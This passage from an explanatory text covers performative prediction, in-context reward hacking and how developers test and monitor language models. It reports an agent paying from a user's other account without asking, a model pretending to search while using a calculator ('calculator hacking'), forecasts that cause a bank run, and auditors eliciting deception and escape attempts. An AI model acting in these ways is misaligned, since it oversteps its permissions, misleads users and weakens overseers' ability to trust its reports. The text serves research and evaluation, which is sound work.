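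Each version only matched its data. Version B was selected because its predictions made themselves come true slightly more reliably, and it may be worse for everyone. This drift requires repeated retraining on outcomes that the machine has influenced, but the machine doesn't need to understand its influence.

### Why training on finished text does not reward steering

The main objection to all this is that developers collect a language model's pretraining text before training starts. If the model predicts a law about potatoes and the document has "corn", training makes "corn" more likely, but the next document is the same whatever the model predicted. The model's output therefore can't make later text easier to predict, just as no value of q could change the last term of L(q).

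Byrnes imagined a system that writes "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" and asks for input of only zeros, which it could then predict perfectly. In reply, interstice noted that the plea would itself be a bad prediction. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, would make the plea less likely and give it no credit for the easy zeros. Byrnes answered that training might still reward general habits, such as using any available pattern to predict the next word. A very capable system with those habits might work out its own situation as a side effect. That is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than the claim that training rewards steering.

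*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) accepts the objection that training gives a model no reason to account for the influence of its predictions, since they never affected the training data. But training also gives it no reason to ignore that influence, because the data contained no case where the model's prediction should have changed the outcome and didn't. When someone asks about a future that the answer will affect, the model's response therefore depends on how it generalises. It could imitate the many people in its training text who reason about the effects of their own forecasts.

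One example is a model trained on past stock prices and news. Its owners ask it to predict a share's price in a year, then trade on the answer. If the model takes their trading into account, it might predict a fall that triggers a sell-off and so makes the price fall. Each shareholder would prefer the price to rise, but anyone who expects it to fall is better off selling.

Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that a predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier. Myopia would rule out sacrificing the queen to make the opponent's reply easier to predict, but it would still allow a prediction that helps cause the share price to fall, because the fall makes that same prediction more accurate.

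Language models also influence training text more than they used to. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model's training data may include text influenced by a close predecessor of that model. A company that trains each new model on web text that includes its older models' output is doing something similar to the Predict-O-Matic's retraining, though much other text dilutes the effect.

### A forecast that pays for a bank run

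The loss in language-model training is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, and notes that most later work has kept it.

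Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers react so that the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An announcement of 10, 60 or 90 percent is exactly right once made. The paper calls these values fixed points and uses them as its standard of honesty. The expected loss is 0.33 at both 10 and 90 percent, so the score does not favour the forecast that saves the bank.

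By the formula, a forecaster that minimises its expected loss would announce about 97 percent rather than any of the three. That announcement makes the true probability about 94 percent and brings the loss down to 0.25, while the best announcement at the low end, between 5 and 6 percent, has a loss of 0.30. The forecaster would therefore cause the run and overstate its probability.

This exaggeration also occurs outside banking. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for such questions, a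 scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is bounded. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

These results concern a forecaster that compares possible announcements by their expected scores. With retraining, the final forecast depends on the starting one. If the newspaper starts at 50 percent and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the observed frequency of runs, the forecast falls towards 10 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, the forecast rises towards 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that several procedures of this kind end at or near fixed points. These procedures can still settle on a harmful forecast, but they do not search for the most predictable outcome.

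### When training does reward steering

A developer could give the chess predictor an incentive to play B by training it on its own games, adding up the loss over each whole game, and rewarding every choice that led to a low total. Training it on its own games isn't enough if the loss on each move affects only the prediction of that move, because B then gets no credit for making the reply easy to predict.

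Developers have little reason to train a chatbot to make its users predictable, but they do reward its behaviour over whole tasks and conversations. When that reward depends on people's reactions, it also favours behaviour that changes those people. The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update created this kind of feedback loop, because users rated replies and their ratings shaped later ones.

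*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds two possibilities. A model might learn to search among predictions by their expected score, as the bank forecaster does, or people might develop models by a process other than gradient descent. Choosing between finished versions of a model is one such process. Suppose a company tests one version that plays A 60 percent of the time and has an average loss of 1.38 on live replies, and another that plays A 50 percent of the time and has an average loss of 1.15. If the company keeps the version with the lower loss, it keeps the one that plays B more often, even if no training step rewarded B.

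Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection on small learners. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. They worried that a change in the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the loss or reward.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for any single round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This raises the expected loss by about 0.25 in the current round and removes the other number's variance in the next. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many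 learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often predicted more than 0.5.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives an agent a higher immediate reward than cooperating, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Because the researchers set the agents to count only the immediate reward, the agents should have defected, but population-based training often made them cooperate.

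Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, even without selection between learners. In those runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −1/2 when it defected. Its value estimates reflected this correlation rather than the effect of its current move. A developer can therefore set a system to ignore the future and still get behaviour that looks like investment in it.

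Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, in which showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones and affects which users come back. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner than those trained ordinarily, and changed their users faster. When the two were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy but more above it, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

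As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the ordinary level in most versions of the two simple tests, but it did not work well for the recommender. The recommender was a single-layer network, and the researchers had written the changes in users into the simulation. The experiments show that selection can reveal such an incentive, but not how often this happens with language models.

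A model might also come to pursue later accuracy without any of these rewards, because that is how it generalised from prediction. Hubinger and colleagues, who discuss this mainly as a risk, note that it would matter most when people feed a model's output back into it over many steps, since early outputs could then make later ones easier to predict. One remedy is to ask the model only about the past, which would stop a prediction from directly affecting its own outcome but would also make the model much less useful. The researchers are generally pessimistic about another remedy, asking the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its output, partly because other AI systems in that world might still work out what it would have predicted.

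### In-context reward hacking

A feedback loop can also produce optimisation when nobody changes the model's parameters. The loop runs through the text in the model's context, which records what the model did and what happened next. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, studies this under the name in-context reward hacking. Let R(w) measure how well a state of the world w satisfies the stated goal, and let S(w) measure harmful side effects. A run from state w₀ to state wₙ counts as in-context reward hacking if

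R(wₙ) > R(w₀) and S(wₙ) > S(w₀)

The definition requires only that both rise, not that the model sought the side effect or even that pursuing the goal caused it.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news headlines in the style of four American news organisations. On each turn it had to write a more engaging tweet than the previous one. GPT-3.5 compared the two, and the winner became the starting point for the next turn. Over about ten turns, the tweets became more engaging, as judged by GPT-3.5, and more toxic, as measured by a standard classifier. Tweets about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul reported tragic news at first, but by the end they included the line "Demand CHANGE or it could be YOUR city next."

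The rise in toxicity was small in absolute terms: the averages in Pan's chart range from about 0.04 to 0.10 on a classifier scale from 0 to 1. Part of the rise may have come from repeatedly asking GPT-4 for something more engaging, regardless of which tweet had won. Choosing the winners at random while keeping the request the same would show how much the feedback contributed.

Telling GPT-4 that the tweet should not be toxic reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When Pan repeated the experiment with three sizes of Claude 3, the larger models' tweets were more engaging and more toxic. He thinks this is because larger models follow instructions better and so exploit what the instructions leave out. The effect also appeared when four agents competed and each saw only the most engaging tweet of the previous round, so hiding a model's own earlier tweets from it would not reliably prevent the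 effect.

The other main experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the software an agent controls. Pan had the simulator return up to three errors per task. In one run, GPT-3.5 had to send John $332, but the account held too little money. It tried to add $1,000, but the bank details were invalid. It then looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without asking.

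Pan reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the errors to complete more tasks and that their violations became more severe after each error. The first result is weaker evidence than the second because his measure of helpfulness adds up the scores of all tasks with at most a given number of errors. Since no score is negative, the total cannot fall as that number rises. The violations could have become more severe because agents take their most consequential actions late in a task, but in a separate test on the same 144 tasks, GPT-3.5 committed more violations when errors were more frequent.

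A human assistant who met the same error might also try another account, and would probably be wrong to do so without asking. The agent didn't need a hidden goal to try it. Its task was to pay John, the error blocked the usual way of doing so, and nothing in the text ruled out the other account. This is specification gaming brought on by feedback, and a developer who tested the agent only on payments that went through would miss it.

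These models are now old and the settings were simulated, but feedback loops also occur in public use. Pan recounts how a user got Microsoft's Sydney chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and tweeted them. In a later conversation with the same user, Sydney found the tweet and became hostile. Pan also writes that feedback loops later led to misalignment in Grok and OpenAI's Codex, but does not analyse those cases in the thesis's discussion of the experiments.

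### What language models have and have not been shown to do

Pan's experiments show that when a language model's outputs return as input, they can increase both a stated goal and its side effects without further training. The experiments do not show a predictor making its input more predictable. The models were prompted to seek engagement or complete a task, and in the tweet experiment a second model did part of the optimising by choosing the winning tweets.

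There is also some evidence that language models look ahead, and a program that always picks a model's most likely text will favour continuations with little variety. The remaining steps are theoretical for language models, because the proofs about scoring rules concern idealised forecasters, and only much simpler learners have changed their own inputs when a training procedure revealed the incentive to do so. It is still a conjecture that a model trained on finished text could learn to steer what comes next to make its later predictions more accurate.

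In 2019, Byrnes set the experiment as homework for his readers, asking whether manipulative prediction happens in language models and under what conditions. A direct answer is hard to find even in work from 2025 and 2026, which has done more to develop the theory. That theory does not always treat steering as a fault. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they produce, and a system that always forces the reply meets that standard.

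Chess would suit this experiment. Researchers could take a small model that has learned from finished games, let copies of it play, and train some copies on each move's own loss and others on the total loss of the game. Only the second group should drift towards forced replies. A more interesting test would be to tell the original model in its prompt, before any of this training, that it will have to predict the rest of the game. If it then chose forced replies more often than people do, even when sampled at a temperature of 1, that would be the first sign of the generalisation that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

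## How developers can anticipate uses and behaviour

Byrnes arrived at the idea of manipulative prediction by reasoning from a training objective, before anyone had observed it. Developers can predict more ordinary faults the same way, and researchers have tested some such predictions on real models.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrow their approach from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year, and they remember places better than scrub jays, relatives that depend less on stored food. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have guessed which has the better memory. Similarly, someone who knows that a language model learned to predict internet text can guess where it will make mistakes. McCoy and colleagues made three predictions:

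1. Models do worse on rare tasks than on common tasks of the same difficulty.
2. Models do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
3. Improbable input also lowers accuracy, but less than improbable output does.

The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Only one sentence fits a message in a simple cipher, so a model that had learned the cipher perfectly could decode the message without using P(output), the general probability of the sentence. Real models learn the cipher imperfectly. Suppose a model estimates that the right sentence fits the message 100 times better than a certain wrong one, but that the wrong one is 1,000 times more likely as English. The model then gives the wrong sentence 10 times the probability of the right one. If it had learned the cipher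 well enough to raise the factor of 100 to 100,000, it would give the right sentence 100 times the probability of the wrong one.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, such as sorting, counting and decoding ciphers. They took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make less probable sentences, then shuffled the words of those sentences to make very improbable ones. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

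| Task | Condition and accuracy (%) | Harder condition and accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Probable answer, 51 | Improbable answer, 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer, 97 | Improbable answer, 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant, 42 | Rare variant, 23 |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probable input, 21 | Improbable input, 11 |

The mistakes were often fluent. Internet users commonly hide spoilers with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and GPT-4 correctly decoded one such message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is no harder to decode but much rarer online, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

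McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others. They used simple prompts and acknowledge that asking a model to work step by step can make it much more accurate. They also left post-training out of their analysis, reasoning that next-token prediction takes up far more of the training. That omission may be reasonable for ciphers, but an analysis without post-training would not have helped anyone predict Claudius's discounts.

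In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested how far the effects of answer probability and task frequency persist in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. However, it was almost as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for first letters.

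Scores this close to 100 percent can hide a difference in difficulty. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter acronyms, although it got nearly all of them right. A developer could therefore use the length of a model's reasoning as an early sign of trouble. The o1 results date from 2024, and newer models may need even harder tests to show a difference.

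Developers can use this kind of reasoning to decide where to look, but not to predict how large an effect will be. Nobody could have calculated GPT-4's 13 percent from the formula for its loss. The reasoning also doesn't help developers predict which jobs people will give the model.

### Why uses are hard to foresee

A developer can predict a model's overall loss quite accurately before training it. On a graph with logarithmic axes, loss falls along a nearly straight line as computing power, data and parameters increase. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this regularity encourages companies to build larger models, while their specific abilities and uses remain hard to predict. They compare loss to the average temperature of a season and a single ability to the weather on one day.

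Three-digit addition shows how suddenly a language model's scores can rise with its size. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Part of this jump may come from the marking, because a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and errors fall on them independently, getting 8 percent of sums right means getting about 43 percent of digits right, and 80 percent of sums means about 93 percent of digits. The underlying skill may therefore have grown more steadily than the scores, but someone who needs correct sums still sees a sudden change.

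Uses are harder to predict than abilities because people can type anything. Developers find out that a model can do a job only when somebody tries it. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, a job usually done by specialised software, and found that larger models were better at a simple version of it with very little training data. They also cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, as a back door to all of GPT-3's abilities. That is an overstatement, because the game used a fine-tuned model and some replies secretly came from GPT-2, but players did use it to ask about ethics.

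Developers can still foresee some uses. OpenAI's model card for GPT-2 listed games and chatbots, and both soon appeared. Guessing how common each use will be is harder. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex. It then stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

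This is good evidence that OpenAI's list was too short, but weaker evidence that its original fears were mistaken, because the company could count only the misuse it detected. A careful disinformation campaign is presumably harder to detect than an advertisement for a miracle cure.

Developers can correct such guesses by studying real conversations, but this raises a privacy problem. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Software removed names and other identifying details, and the paper gives only overall rates. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' programs. Some of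 these exclusions protect people, but they also hide many unusual uses. For example, a firm that put a model in charge of a shop would connect to the model through the firm's own program, so those conversations would be missing.

Outsiders have to rely on published conversations. WildChat contains a million of them from 2023 and 2024, collected from users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the conversations in its sample had at most two messages from the user, and that 3 percent contained only a greeting. People who know that strangers will read their chats probably also ask for personal advice less often.

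### Changing one feature that should not matter

A developer who suspects a fault can test for it with two prompts that differ in one feature that should not affect the answer, or at least not its difficulty. McCoy and colleagues paired the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiply by 9/5 and add 32, with an equally simple one, multiply by 7/5 and add 31. For the input 328, GPT-4 applied the familiar formula correctly but got the other one wrong.

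The garden-centre chatbot would need a different pair of prompts. Its ratings favoured agreement, so its maker might ask 200 plant questions that each contain a mistake, once plainly and once with the remark that the customer has grown cacti for thirty years. Suppose the model corrects the mistake in both versions of 150 questions, only in the plain version of 30, only in the version with the remark for 6, and in neither version of 14.

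Only the last 36 questions help show whether the remark matters. If the remark had no effect, they should split about evenly, 18 to 18, with a standard deviation of √36/2, or 3. A split of 30 to 6 is four standard deviations from that, so chance is a very poor explanation. The customer's boast evidently makes the model less willing to correct her. Comparing the two totals, 180 and 156 out of 200, would give the same difference but ignore the fact that both totals come from the same questions.

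Paired prompts take little effort, and the tester doesn't need to know how often real customers boast. However, they can detect only faults caused by differences that someone has thought to test.

### Automated auditors

Some developers use a language model to search more widely for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which an auditor model converses with the model under test. A researcher gives the auditor a short instruction, such as a situation to explore, and the auditor invents the users and the results of any software the model calls. A judge model then scores the transcripts. With 111 instructions, the tool elicited deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with misuse among 14 models. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic,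 because models may notice when a scene is artificial.

Petri is meant for finding behaviour that nobody has described yet. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring behaviour that someone can already describe. One model studies the description, invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, and plays through them with the model under test. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the tool reports the share that scored at least 7. The researchers compared 16 models on four behaviours, including a tendency to favour themselves, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

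To check Bloom, its developers gave Claude models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The tool separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. On 40 transcripts, the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

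The choice of auditor can greatly change the result. In one test, models were secretly instructed to become more and more peppy. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the scores of the instructed and ordinary models differed by about one point, compared with about six for the other auditors. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour. A high score doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke it.

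Petri's summary scores may also be weaker evidence about rare and serious deception than they appear. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge model look for any misaligned behaviour in 15 models' replies to ordinary WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. One explanation is that models that behave well in everyday chats also behave well when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that everyday faults, such as made-up facts and bad judgement about when to refuse, may largely determine both rankings.

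### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's researchers forecast a new model's misbehaviour using real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After the release, the researchers count the same kinds in real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was. They described an early version of the method in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues tested it on later releases.

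They compared this with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half between releases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. When smaller changes were included, replaying conversations was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

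The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. On their main measure of accuracy, replaying conversations predicted the rates no better overall than simply assuming that each kind would be as common as in the previous model. Replaying gave the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the software in their simulation and the real product, which engineers can fix. They also found that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, although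 they already knew what to look for and the fault was fairly common.

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests.

Conversations with agents are harder to replay because they may include hundreds of commands that read or change files, and running those commands again could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the results of the commands. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past results and read-only network services, a referee model judged its continuations to be the real ones 49.5 percent of the time,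 where 50 percent would mean the referee could not tell them apart. Without that access, the figure was 11.6 percent.

Sheahan and Carroll show that forecasts based on WildChat conversations instead of recent traffic were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to work with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat's users were mostly chatting, so their conversations gave a model few chances to lie about a tool.

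Even last month's traffic leaves a similar gap, because people chose what to ask the old model based on what it could do. If the new model is the first that can run a shop, nobody will have asked the old one to, so replaying its conversations won't show how the new one treats customers.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. Setting it equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

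(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no examples of a fault, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is at most about 0.3 percent. For other numbers of tests with no faults, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Sheahan and Carroll use this arithmetic for their 100,000 conversations, which would very probably contain at least one example of any fault with a rate of 0.003 percent.

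If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3 percent allows 3,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Fifty versions of one scenario are weaker evidence than fifty different scenarios, because the formula assumes independent tests.

A more serious assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2 percent of uses involve a task the testers never thought of, and the model fails at it one time in five. Those failures alone amount to 0.4 percent of all uses, which is above the supposed limit. All 1,000 tests can still pass, because none of them involves that task.

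If the developer had drawn the 1,000 tests at random from real use, about 20 would have involved that job. The chance of seeing no failure would then have been 0.996^1000, or less than 2 percent. Random samples of real use can therefore find faults in jobs that no one has listed, as long as people are already using the model for those jobs and the sample doesn't exclude them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

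A test that records only success or failure does not show how likely each outcome was. One prompt may produce a harmful reply once in a billion attempts and another once in a thousand, but a tester who tries each prompt once will probably see two harmless replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt and study how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

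Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows approximately

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants, which they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test set. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million of producing the harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. The developer can estimate this without having seen a single harmful reply.

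Small risks also add up over many prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts has one chance in 10,000 of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent.

The researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. The direction of the error also matters for safety. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of saying the same thing.

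Another experiment comes closer to out-of-domain use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different personalities and jobs, in fields such as sales and medicine, and had it answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A developer could use such forecasts to estimate how badly a model might behave under the worst of many job descriptions, though choosing a multiple-choice answer is very different from taking the action it describes.

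Jones and colleagues assume that the tests and the later prompts come from the same source, and they say they did not study what happens when the source changes. Their method extends the calculation for 1,000 clean tests to much rarer failures, but both depend on this assumption. The method also requires a description of the failure, so it would not have helped anyone anticipate a fault as odd as calculator hacking.

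### Restricting, staging and monitoring

Since no test covers every use, developers also have to decide how to release a model. They can forbid or block some uses, give access to a few people at a time, or monitor what happens after release.

| Approach | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting uses | Harm from uses that someone foresaw and can recognise | Loss of harmless uses, false alarms |
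| Staged release | Widespread harm from faults that early users run into | Delay, and unequal access |
| Monitoring after release | Repetition of harm that has already occurred | Harm before detection, loss of privacy, staff |

A restriction works only if it targets the way people misuse the model. OpenAI at first limited the length of GPT-3's replies because earlier disinformation campaigns had relied on long articles. The limit stopped honest users from generating long texts, but when OpenAI relaxed it for a few customers, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short, misleading messages might be the greater risk. A limit on how fast customers could send requests was more useful. It was meant to curb spam, and it also helped customers control their spending.

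A staged release lets a developer discover dangers through limited use rather than having to guess them in advance. OpenAI began GPT-3 as a private trial and removed the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. Suppose 1,000 people use a new model ten times a day for a month, for a total of 300,000 uses. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses should appear about three times, with only a 5 percent chance of not appearing at all. After a full release with a million uses a day, it would appear ten times a day. But somebody has to recognise the fault, and GPT-4o's trial users mostly liked being flattered. Early users are also often programmers and enthusiasts, who may not use the model for the same tasks as other people.

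Of the three, only monitoring can catch a use that begins a year after release, but it is also the only one that can't work until someone has been harmed. If a fault causes 3,000 failures a day and the company takes three days to notice it and another to repair it, the fault will cause 12,000 failures. That may be acceptable for bad recipes but not for dangerous medical advice. Monitoring can also invade users' privacy, as it did when Latitude's staff read AI Dungeon players' private stories.

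Developers can use failures found by monitoring to improve later tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. By the company's own account, when the model did better on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look permissible can together produce an unacceptable result.

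The choice between blocking a use and trying it depends mostly on whether people can undo the harm. A developer who fears an irreversible failure has reason to block the use, even if this means blocking many harmless ones. When mistakes are easy to correct, a small trial followed by monitoring usually leads to smaller losses than blocking.

### Refereeing a debate

Suppose a league of school debating clubs wants a general language model to judge its practice debates. Two teams submit written speeches, and the model names a winner and gives reasons. The goal is to decide which team argued better under the league's rules, even if the other team's position is true.

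Nothing in the model's training specifically rewarded judging a debate by the quality of its arguments. Next-token prediction favours the verdict that usually follows similar text, so if most people who write about school uniforms dislike them, the model may too seldom rule in favour of uniforms. Human ratings favour agreeable replies, so the model may call every debate close, or change its verdict when the losing team complains. Training with automatic rewards often checks for a correct answer, which might lead the model to score whether a claim is true rather than how well it is argued.

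Students will probably write some speeches with a chatbot, perhaps the same model that acts as referee, which could then favour its own writing. For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues measured how much Claude models favoured an option connected with themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it reasoned more, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Declining is honest but leaves the league without a verdict, so a human must be able to step in.

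The league should think about what else people will do with the referee. Students can submit drafts to it in private and keep the version that wins, and some will address it directly in their speeches. Teachers may use its verdicts as grades. A short pilot with two or three clubs would show which of these happen first.

These guesses lead to a list of tests, each of which changes one feature of an old debate:

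| Change | Correct result | Fault if the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels "Team A" and "Team B" | The same speeches win | Preference for a label |
| Pad one speech with repetition | No gain for that team | Preference for length |
| Move the argument to an invented topic | The same team wins | Reliance on popular opinion |
| Have the losers object without a new argument | The verdict stands | Eagerness to agree |
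| Say that the referee wrote one speech | The same team wins | Favouring itself |
| Delete one team's answer to the main objection | That team's mark falls | Failure to follow the debate |

The last test is necessary because a referee that always voted for the side proposing the motion would pass all the others. If the model fails it, the league can ask the model which objections went unanswered. If the model identifies them but didn't lower the mark, it has read the debate correctly and is judging it by some other standard. If it can't identify them, it probably isn't able to do the job yet.

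Each debate should also go to the model twice unchanged, because some verdicts will differ by chance. Human judges provide another comparison. If two experienced judges agree on 80 percent of debates, a model that agrees with them 78 percent of the time does about as well as a third judge would. An auditing tool, preferably using a judge model from another company, could then generate complaints from losing teams that are more persuasive than any the league has thought of.

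Suppose the label swap changes no verdict in 1,000 old debates. In a season of 2,000 debates, the 95 percent upper bound is then about six verdicts that depend on a label, which is tolerable for practice. But students wrote the old speeches for human judges. Once they write for the model, the speeches will change, and the league will have to repeat the tests on new debates.

The league could therefore start with practice debates only, keep a human judge alongside the model for the first term, and let teams appeal to a human after that. It should not use the verdicts for grades or prizes, since those give students more reason to look for the model's weaknesses. During the season, someone should read the successful appeals and also a random sample of the other debates, because a team that wins unfairly is unlikely to complain.
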